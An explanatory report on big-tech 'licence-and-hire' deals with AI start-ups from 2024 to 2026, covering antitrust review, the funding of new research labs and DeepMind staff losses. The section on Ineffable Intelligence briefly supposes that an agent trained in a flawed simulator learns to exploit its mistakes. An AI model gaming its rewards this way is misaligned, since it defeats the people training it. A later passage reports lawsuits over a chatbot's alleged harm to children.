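The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which began in 2000, has stayed independent the longest and needed hardly any compute. For most of its history it worked on the mathematics of how a very capable AI might reason and what goals it might have. Donations of a few million dollars a year were enough to fund it. It had no product and its papers interested few companies, so hardly anyone tried to hire its staff as a group. In 2024 its leaders concluded that the technical work was unlikely to succeed in time and turned to persuading governments to halt the development of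 more powerful systems. Its donors allowed the change, which would have been hard to propose to an owner like Google.

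## Licence-and-hire deals and the competition authorities, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million as part of a deal to hire nearly all the staff of the chatbot company Inflection AI. The staff were free to quit, but Inflection had investors who might sue and software that its staff could not lawfully take with them, so Microsoft paid to settle both matters without buying the company. It apparently paid nothing to the Allen Institute for AI when it hired at least ten people from there in 2026, who were also free to quit. Since the Inflection deal, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have made similar deals, the largest worth up to $20 billion. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States have had to decide whether hiring a company's staff can amount to buying the company.

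### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman founded Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, whose earlier start-up Google had bought for DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board. Their product was Pi, a free chatbot they designed to be warm and sympathetic as well as accurate. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces merger law in Britain, obtained the contracts when it investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft got Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claim over the hiring before it made job offers to the staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, enlarged the line of credit and took over computing clusters.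 It agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection temporarily, because their replacements needed help to keep the systems running.

Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It said it had not wanted Pi, Pi's users or the trademark, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. But the licence cost $620 million, which is a lot for protection against lawsuits when the promise not to sue over the hiring cost only $30 million. The fee makes more sense as compensation for Inflection's investors, and American Action Forum's *FTC eyes reverse acquihires in AI sector* reports that Inflection used the money to pay them.

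According to press reports at the time, early investors received 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times. Inflection had announced raising about $1.5 billion in all, so Microsoft's payment alone could not have covered these payouts. Inflection presumably also returned unspent cash, or had received part of the $1.5 billion in a form other than cash.

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the deal. It began offering its model to other businesses, including through Microsoft's cloud service. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to save computing power and let users export their conversations.

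### The deals that followed

| Start-up | Date | Large firm | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | $650m | Two founders, nearly all staff |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | Enough to return investors' $414m | Founders, about two-thirds of staff |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | $2.7bn | Both founders, about 30 of 130 staff |
| Covariant | August 2024 | Amazon | $380m | Three founders, about a quarter of staff |
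| Scale AI | June 2025 | Meta | $14.3bn, for 49% of the shares | Founder and a few others |
| Windsurf | July 2025 | Google | $2.4bn | Two founders, about 40 staff |
| Groq | December 2025 | Nvidia | $17bn or $20bn | Founder, president, most staff |
| Contextual AI | May 2026 | Google | $80m to $100m | Chief executive, more than 20 researchers |
| Poolside | August 2026 | Nvidia | $6bn, plus $1bn for shares | Job offers to 109 staff; founders stayed |

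Other similar deals include Apple's with Prompt AI in October 2025, according to Analysis Group, and Nvidia's with Enfabrica, which designs networking chips. Nvidia spent more than $900 million on its deal, according to Newsio's *Nvidia just spent over $900 million to hire Enfabrica CEO* (2025).

Amazon's two deals in 2024 left many employees at the original companies. Adept, which built software agents, kept about a third of its staff but lost its founders and gave up raising money to train large models. Covariant, which makes software that lets warehouse robots pick up objects, kept three-quarters of its staff to serve its customers. The $380 million price of the Covariant deal comes from a whistleblower's complaint, reported by the Washington Post, that accused Amazon of structuring the deal to avoid merger review.

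Windsurf, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, is the clearest case of founders doing better than their staff. OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the deal stalled, reportedly because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have covered Windsurf's too. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired on 11 July 2025, and Google announced the same day that it was hiring the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about forty researchers and engineers. TechCrunch reported that roughly half of the $2.4 billion Google paid went to investors and half to pay packages for the people it hired, with much of that second half going to the two founders.

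That left about 250 employees at a company without its leaders. Many of these employees, especially recent hires, had received nothing. The following Monday, Cognition, which makes an AI programmer called Devin, bought what remained of Windsurf. It gave every employee a share of the proceeds and waived the usual rule that staff lose their shares if they leave within a year. Three weeks later it laid off thirty of them and offered the rest money to leave.

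Ordinary staff are at risk of losing out in these deals because the large firm negotiates with the founders, pays the company, and has no duty to anyone it doesn't hire. In a purchase, the buyer usually takes over or replaces the shares that staff have not yet earned, as Salesforce did at MetaMind. After a licence-and-hire deal, employees who stay behind still hold options in a company that has just lost its best people. What they receive depends on whether the board distributes the licence fee and how generously it treats unearned shares.

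Some later deals treated staff better. Axios reported that under Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, about nine in ten Groq employees were due to move to Nvidia. It said Nvidia would pay cash for the shares employees had earned and replace the rest with its own stock, and that even people who had been at Groq for less than a year would receive something. The row over Windsurf five months earlier may have influenced these terms, since founders who want to start another company need engineers to trust them.

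### Contextual AI, Poolside and an ordinary purchase

In May 2026 Google DeepMind hired more than twenty researchers from Contextual AI, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Contextual helps businesses build chatbots that look up answers in their own documents. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put the payment at roughly $100 million, and Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) put it at $80 million to $90 million, both citing unnamed sources. Contextual had raised about $100 million, so its investors probably recovered most of their money but made no profit.

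Nvidia's deal with Poolside that August was different because the founders stayed. Poolside trained AI models that write code, and called the system it used to build them its Model Factory. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, offer jobs to 109 people and invest another $1 billion in the remaining company. Eiso Kant, the chief executive, had said a month earlier that Poolside had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, so Nvidia was trying to hire nearly all of them. According to Forkast, the newsletter Newcomer broke the story from a letter to Poolside's investors, and Bloomberg and The Information then confirmed it. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* quotes the letter at length.

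The letter told investors that the deal was "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire", and that Poolside would distribute the entire $6 billion to them by the end of 2027. At Inflection, too, the licence fee went to the investors, and nearly all the technical staff went to the large firm. Poolside's founders kept the company's name and its shares but said they were not ready to describe their new plan.

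According to the letter, Poolside stopped because it could not raise enough money for computing power. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, but it missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The founders thought they could have matched the best models with 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips, but they expected the following year's models to need a cluster more than ten times larger. The same difficulty drove DeepMind to Google in 2014, when the sums were far smaller. Nobody has explained why the licence was worth $6 billion to Nvidia, which already builds its own open models and was an investor in Poolside.

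Some AI companies buy start-ups outright. Mistral, the French developer of language models, bought Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up that trains neural networks to simulate physical processes such as the flow of air around a car. Emmi was a spinout of NXAI, a company in Linz built around the research of Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented a neural network that dominated language technology before the transformer. Emmi had raised €15 million in its first round. Mistral had little to gain from a licence-and-hire deal, because its revenue is far below the level at which the European Commission reviews mergers, and no authority was likely to regard it as too powerful. It also wanted Emmi's technology for its industrial customers, so it had a use for the company as well as the team.

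### Noam Shazeer's return to Google

Google paid more in the deal that brought Noam Shazeer back than it had paid for DeepMind, and he stayed for less than two years. Shazeer first joined Google in 2000 and was one of eight people who wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, later built a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but Google would not release it. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In March 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion.

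Character.AI trained its own models, and by 2024 it was struggling to pay for them. That August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired both founders and about thirty others. Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from his large stake. About a hundred people stayed and kept the product running, mostly on models that other companies had built. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

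A licence does not bind the people the large firm hires, and California does not let an employer bar its staff from joining a competitor. Google could keep Shazeer only by offering pay, interesting work and computers, and OpenAI could offer all three. But the money Google spent wasn't necessarily wasted, because Gemini went from trailing OpenAI's models to competing with the best of them while Shazeer helped to lead it.

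Parents also sued both Google and Character.AI over harm to their children, including a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a character on Character.AI's service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A licence-and-hire deal is supposed to leave the start-up's liabilities with the start-up, but it evidently does this less reliably when the product's founders worked for the large firm both before and after they built it.

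### What triggers a review in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department about large acquisitions and then wait, usually for thirty days, before completing them. If the agencies ask for more documents, the wait can last most of a year. The minimum deal size rises annually and has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to the law firm Torys (2026).

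The duty to file covers purchases of voting shares and assets. Employees do not count as assets because they can leave, so hiring them does not trigger the duty, however much it costs. An exclusive licence can count, because the owner gives up the right to let anyone else use the technology, but a non-exclusive one normally does not, because the owner keeps its rights and only agrees not to sue one user. A firm can therefore pay billions of dollars to hire a company's whole staff and take a non-exclusive licence to all its technology without having to file. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, also fell outside the duty because the shares carried no votes.

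A separate law, the Clayton Act, forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the parties had to report them. The agencies can use it against a deal that has already closed, but a deal made to hire people is hard to undo, because a court that can make a company sell a factory cannot make engineers return to their old jobs.

Under HSR rule 801.90, if companies adopt a structure "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", the agencies disregard it and look at the substance of the deal. The rule matters most for Groq, and HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) discusses it in that context. An agency would have to prove that the companies intended to avoid the obligation, and then show that the deal was in substance a purchase of shares or assets. The second step looks harder. If officials ignore the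 form of the Inflection deal, they still find a group of people who changed jobs and a licence that any other company could have bought.

### Inflection before the European authorities

Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. The Act defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a buyer can acquire one without buying a company or any shares. The CMA had already said in its guidance that a group of employees and their know-how could count as an enterprise if they enabled a business activity to continue.

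Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", the lawyers' term for things a firm could buy separately on the open market, such as equipment or individual workers. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually, and that the offers did not depend on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology, and the people Microsoft had hired were working on Copilot.

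The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring similar people one at a time, and concluded that it had. The team arrived with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could go straight on with the consumer products it had planned at Inflection. The CMA reasoned that because models in this field go out of date within months, old software is worth little without the people who develop it, so the team is the core of the business. It considered the staff and their know-how sufficient on their own, though the licence strengthened the case.

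Microsoft's arrangement to lend staff back to Inflection weakened its argument, because Inflection could hardly have kept the business going alone if its new staff needed the old ones to run it.

The CMA also needed a British connection, and Inflection's sales were too small to provide one. It relied instead on a test that the merging businesses together supply at least 25% of some product in the UK, with the deal adding to the share. Measured by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than five percentage points. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it material influence over OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, the share would probably have been below 25%.

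The CMA found that it could review the deal, and cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi had very few British users and, unlike several rivals, had not gained or kept many more. Competitors said they could copy Pi's friendly manner if customers came to value it, and none of the business customers who had looked at Inflection's models saw any reason to prefer them to others.

Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer, objected that "a vast number of companies" might now have to assess whether their hiring was a merger, according to Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision* (2024). His concern is fair, but the decision contains limits. Ordinary recruitment does not transfer a working business, and most start-ups have no measurable share of supply in Britain. The difficult cases fall between ordinary recruitment and the transfer of a business. Microsoft's hiring of the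 core of the Olmo team from the Allen Institute moved a group that had worked together, but involved no licence, waiver or agreement with the institute, which went on releasing software for training models.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but could not review it. Inflection's sales were too low for the EU's ordinary merger rules to apply, so the Commission used a provision that lets member states refer a merger to it, and seven did. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail, that a country cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review itself. All seven countries withdrew their requests. In its statement on 18 September, the European Commission (2024) still described the agreements as a merger in the legal sense, noting that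 Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and AI models, while Inflection had announced that it was moving to a different business.

The Dutch authority, ACM, had been one of the seven. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, its chairman, Martijn Snoep, asked for a "call-in" power, which would let it examine small deals that look harmful without requiring companies to report every small deal. Some countries already have this power. Italy used its power that autumn to refer Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai to the Commission, which approved the deal in December.

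Germany came closest to having jurisdiction over the Inflection deal. Its merger law has a threshold based on a deal's price as well as one based on sales, because a young digital company can be valuable long before it earns much, as Noerr's *Aqui-hire* explains. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had not previously thought that merger control covered direct hiring, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025). Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) concluded that the hiring and the agreements together were a de facto takeover, and that the price exceeded the €400 million threshold. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot Pi had too few users there, so the authority closed the case.

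Three authorities agreed that Microsoft had in substance taken over Inflection, but only the CMA examined whether this harmed competition, and it found no harm. Large firms planning similar deals learned that the licence-and-hire form gives little protection from merger review in Europe, but that a start-up with few European customers often falls outside the merger rules.

### The American agencies

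US antitrust agencies have inquired into these deals but have not publicly challenged any in court. In 2024 the FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and asked Amazon for details about its deal with Adept. In 2025 the Justice Department was reportedly examining Google's deal with Character.AI.

Licence-and-hire deals drew more attention after Nvidia announced its deal with Groq on 24 December 2025. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance (Mintz, *AI acquihires under fire*, 2026). He offered no rule for when a hiring deal becomes an acquisition that companies must report. Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department in February. In March the head of the FTC's antitrust staff said that the deals appeared designed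 solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Omar Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called them a "red flag" (Truth on the Market, *Acquihires and Antitrust*). By June Ferguson had told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding such deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were adequate.

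The New York Times revealed in September 2026 that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry into Groq soon after the announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, though most earlier reports put it at $20 billion. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to file was about $53,000 a day in 2025. At that rate, the fine from the announcement to the day the inquiry became public would be roughly $14 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia paid.

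The Groq deal raises a more serious competition question than the Inflection deal did. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that it controls about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre graphics chips, and that Groq's chips were an emerging competitive threat in running trained models. They argued that a non-exclusive licence means little once the engineers have left, because other customers would be licensing a design that Groq can no longer improve as quickly. OpenAI had been talking to Groq about its chips, and the talks stopped after the deal. In March, less than three months after the announcement, Nvidia presented a processor that uses Groq's technology.

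Nvidia argues in its defence that Groq still exists and can license its designs to anyone, which is true. Groq is not an empty shell either, and by August 2026 it had closed a $350 million round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. But that is about half the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months before the deal, and its largest competitor now owns part of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks the department will struggle, because antitrust law is mostly concerned with who controls a company and Nvidia's licence did not change who controls Groq. The senators' point about the engineers is a good economic answer to this, but no court has decided whether it is also a good answer in American law.

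### Avoiding review or saving time

Officials tend to say that buyers use licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review, while people who make the deals cite speed. Microsoft's explanation to the CMA was that it had no use for Inflection's chatbot. That cannot explain the form, because a buyer can purchase a company and close its product, as Twitter did with Whetlab and Salesforce with MetaMind. The form also has drawbacks, since shareholders may pay a second layer of tax and the start-up has to find new managers and a new plan. Founders, investors and large firms are unlikely to have accepted these drawbacks so often without getting something in return.

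The Contextual deal is the best evidence that companies do not always use licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review. Unnamed sources put the price at $80 million to $100 million, well below the $133.9 million filing threshold. Google could probably have bought the whole company without notifying the authorities, but it took a licence instead. Google may have wanted to avoid taking on Contextual's customers and contracts, or it may have become used to this kind of deal. Antitrust authorities were also watching Google closely, so it may have preferred not to own another AI company, even if it did not have to report the purchase.

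In the larger deals, it is hard to tell whether a buyer wanted speed or wanted to avoid merger review, because the review is what takes the time. Google reached its agreement with Windsurf on the day OpenAI's exclusive right ended. Buying the company would have meant waiting at least thirty days, during which Windsurf's engineers could have taken other offers. Research teams are especially vulnerable to such delays. Executives who say they wanted speed may be sincere, as may officials who say those executives were avoiding review.

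Of these deals, Nvidia's with Groq looks the most likely to have been structured to avoid merger review. Nvidia had announced a deal to buy Arm, the British chip designer, in September 2020, but abandoned it in February 2022 after regulators in several countries objected and the FTC sued. Buying Groq outright would have meant another long review, with a real chance of losing. Avoidance is a less obvious motive for the Poolside deal, since Poolside did not compete with Nvidia's chips and its investors will wait until the end of 2027 for their money. Nvidia signed that deal while the Justice Department was investigating the Groq one, so the inquiry evidently did not deter it.

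Ferguson, a Republican, says that aggressive enforcement under President Biden drove companies to the workaround, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC to reportedly closely review Big Tech talent deals from startups*. The timing of the deals only partly supports him. The first date from 2024, a few months after Adobe gave up its $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma following a fifteen-month review. But Meta and Nvidia made the three largest AI deals of this type, with Scale, Groq and Poolside, after Biden left office. Either companies did not expect the new administration to be much more lenient, or they had found that such deals suited them for other reasons.

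The guidance that Ferguson mentioned would be a fair test of whether buyers choose licence-and-hire deals to avoid review. If the FTC required companies to report these deals above the usual threshold, large firms could no longer use them to escape review. Buyers who had no other reason to use them would presumably go back to buying companies, and the start-ups' ordinary staff would more often be paid for their shares.

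## The new research companies of 2025 and 2026

Poolside's founders gave up training large models because they could not raise $2 billion in six weeks for a cluster of chips. Around the same time, researchers who had just left Google and OpenAI were raising $1 billion or more for companies that had no products. In April 2026 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. In December Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, nearly twice what Google had paid for DeepMind. Both were seed rounds, the first substantial money a start-up raises from outside investors, which in most industries comes to a few million dollars.

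The industry calls the new research companies "neolabs" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Two of the most highly valued are Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started in early 2025. Mirendil, whose founders came from Anthropic, is much smaller. It raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

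These companies have no sales, so investors value them by their founders' past research, as the bidders for DNNresearch did in 2012. But the investors buy only a minority of the shares, and the founders keep running the companies.

### What the companies promise

According to Constantin's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026), Silver argues that large language models cannot reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have already written. He wants to build what the company calls a "superlearner", which would discover things for itself through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Its agents would act in simulated worlds and learn from the rewards they received.

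This worked in Go because a Go simulator is exact, takes very little computing time and always shows who won. A simulated chemistry laboratory will be wrong in places, and an agent that earns rewards inside it will learn to exploit the mistakes. A real laboratory is accurate but takes days to return a result. Much of Ineffable's research problem is therefore finding environments that are both fast and accurate. Other labs already use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so Silver disagrees with them mainly about whether to begin from human writing. Even AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that three of Silver's new colleagues built with him at DeepMind, began by imitating recordings of human games.

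Dean's company aims to automate research. In one of its "improvement loops", a software agent changes a model or the code around it, runs an experiment to see whether the change helped, and uses the result to choose the next change. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports more than 5,000 such loops since August, though the count does not show how many found anything useful. He also says his staff are ten times as productive per person as what he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. The company spent its first days building its own file system, version control and scheduler, the kind of work for which Dean and his co-founder Sanjay Ghemawat were famous at Google. It has shown early results to a few companies but has not announced a product.

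In its joint announcement with Nvidia (2026), SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It keeps its method secret, though Nvidia's staff saw some of the research before Nvidia invested. In July 2026 SSI said its research was worth scaling up. Globes expected a first product soon (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), but SSI had no revenue that summer and no plans to sell anything in the near future.

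Thinking Machines Lab is the most conventional of the group. It sells access to Tinker, a service for adapting existing models to customers' own data, and publishes research on its website. In July 2026 it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, and let anyone download the weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 41 billion at a time, because it sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) notes that the company admits Inkling is not the best model available. The company expects firms to want a good model that they can alter, a market that Ai2's and Nvidia's open models also serve.

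| Company | Money | Output so far | Legal form | Investors that also sell chips or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn at $5.1bn (April 2026) | No product | British limited company | Nvidia, Google |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn, valuation undisclosed (December 2026) | Early results for a few companies | Public benefit corporation | Alphabet |
| SSI | $3bn in two reported rounds, then a reported $5bn from Nvidia (July 2026) | No product, secret research | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Nvidia, Alphabet |
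| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn at $12bn (2025), seeking about $5bn more | Paid service, open models, research posts | Public benefit corporation | Nvidia, AMD |

### Investors with something to sell

Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed, two American venture firms, led Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round, and Nvidia and Google also invested. Quartz (2026) cites a report that Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, Cooley, gives a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, so the new investors own about 22% of the company.

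Like Anthropic's cloud investors, Nvidia can profit from selling to a company it has invested in, even if its shares in that company do badly. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) describes a deal that gives SSI both money and access to Nvidia's newest computers. SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within twelve months.

Google is in an odder position because it sells computing to start-ups, competes with these ones, and used to employ many of their founders. Alphabet has invested in Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that it had also invested in SSI, which was then doing most of its work on Google's chips. Google could not keep Silver or Dean, but it has a share in their companies and a good chance of selling them computing. The companies have not published what rights their investors received, so outsiders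 cannot tell whether Google or Nvidia would learn early of a planned sale.

The legal forms give little protection against a sale, since shareholders can sell a public benefit corporation or a British limited company. The founders' votes matter more. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. Silver has promised to give what he makes from Ineffable to charities that save lives, according to *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B to build an AI*. This promise does not make a sale less likely, since a sale would produce the money to give away.

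The British government also owns a small stake in Ineffable. Its Sovereign AI fund invested, and the state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, as Muvija M reported for Reuters. The bank put in less than 2% of the round and could not stop a sale, but British ministers have been able to block takeovers on national security grounds since 2022. They had no comparable law when Google bought DeepMind.

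### Who has left Google DeepMind

Four of the six people Ineffable hired in 2026 as "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind, and all four founders of Discovery Loop came from Google. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's figures on the wider movement of staff. Zeki, a British firm that analyses the market for technical staff, used public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. The counts are probably too low because people without public profiles are missing.

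In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

The ratio depends on how fast a lab hires as well as how fast people leave. If two labs each lose a tenth of their staff in a year, and one hires the equivalent of 20% of its staff while the other hires 120%, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 12 to 1, although their people are equally likely to leave. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%, so Anthropic's ratio would be higher than DeepMind's even if both lost people at the same rate. DeepMind's starting figure of twelve may also be too high, because Google merged its Brain lab into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted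 people who changed the employer on their profiles as new hires.

The decline is still probably real, because it matches what staff told Fortune. They blamed cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but managers then asked them to build products for Google. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the losses coincided with DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left.

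Fortune also reports that specialists in language models and in systems that handle images or sound as well as text made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. It describes this as a net loss, but if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It would then have ended the year with more of them, though they would have been a smaller share of the lab. Newcomers may also not replace someone like Noam Shazeer, who was helping to lead Gemini.

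Researchers who left DeepMind in 2026 usually joined another large lab rather than a new company, though founders such as Silver attract the headlines and the seed money. Anthropic took 25% of those who left, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. The remaining 40% went elsewhere, including to Microsoft, universities and start-ups.

### Refusals, returns and one small sale

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, and Meta instead hired Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and chief executive. Sutskever then became chief executive. He had sold DNNresearch to Google thirteen years earlier, when he was a graduate student and needed Google's computers, but by 2025 he could get computers from investors.

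SSI's price also makes it difficult to buy. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a Chinese trade report, counted 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, which comes to about $970 million per person. That is roughly fifty times Google's final price for DeepMind, which was between $16 million and $22 million per scientist. SSI is secretive and its staff may not all use LinkedIn, but even with a hundred employees the figure would be $320 million per person. A buyer could not justify that price by the cost of hiring the same people elsewhere.

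Thinking Machines lost more people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg proposed buying it in 2025, that Murati declined, and that Meta then approached more than a dozen of her roughly fifty employees. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta that October. Стаценко reported in the Russian business article *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that about a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI with two other early members, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. By June Zoph was leaving OpenAI again, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

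The departures do not seem to have bothered investors much. Talks about a valuation of $50 billion had fallen through, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written brief and not the most reliable source. But in September 2026 Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, more than three times the price of its 2025 round. The first reports, such as The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, put the amount at $1 billion or more, with the venture firm Accel leading. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) gives $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. The company was still raising the money in early November. If investors pay that price, they will be valuing Murati, the models and the promised computers well above the colleagues who left,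 whereas Google valued DeepMind at a price per scientist.

The companies sold so far had raised less. In June 2026 Nvidia hired the team of Essential AI, whose co-founder Ashish Vaswani co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper. Axios called this an expected consolidation of start-ups rather than a defection like Shazeer's. Contextual AI and Poolside took the same path in 2026 through licence-and-hire deals. Nvidia had invested in both Essential AI and Poolside before hiring their people, and it also has stakes in Ineffable and SSI. It knows these companies' research plans and their need for chips, so it would be well placed to make the first offer if one of them ran short of money. None of the four companies in the table had announced a sale by early December.

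### How long $1.2 billion lasts

A research company without revenue runs out of money after

T = M / (n · p + C)

years, where M is the money it has raised, n the number of staff, p the yearly cost of each and C the yearly bill for compute. Discovery Loop has $1.2 billion and 43 people. An assumed $2 million a year per person, including offices, gives a staff bill of $86 million. It is close to the $1.94 million that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned in 2021, and probably too high, because start-ups pay partly in shares.

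The compute bill is much less certain, so the table uses three estimates. The lowest is based on Recursive Superintelligence, Richard Socher's company, which agreed to spend $410 million with Amazon over several years (assumed here to be three). The middle one assumes renting 10,000 of the newest chips around the clock at $4 an hour each, because Poolside's founders thought they needed at least that many to match the best models. The highest is based on Reflection AI, which has been paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $150 million a month since July, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build open models. The column for $200 million, the size of Mirendil's round, assumes the same team of 43.

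| Compute | Compute bill per year | Total cost per year | $200m lasts | $1.2bn lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive's contract, over three years | $137m | $223m | 11 months | 5.4 years |
| 10,000 chips at $4 an hour | $350m | $436m | 5 to 6 months | 2.8 years |
| Reflection's contract | $1.8bn | $1.89bn | 5 to 6 weeks | 8 months |

Pay hardly matters except in the first row. With 10,000 chips, halving pay would add less than four months, while a one-quarter fall in chip rents would add about eight. Rents were falling in December 2026, according to a report in The Information that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarises. The head of one AI start-up called the softer market a "welcome correction" for companies like these. But cheaper chips also help their larger rivals, and a lab that needs to keep up may simply rent more of them.

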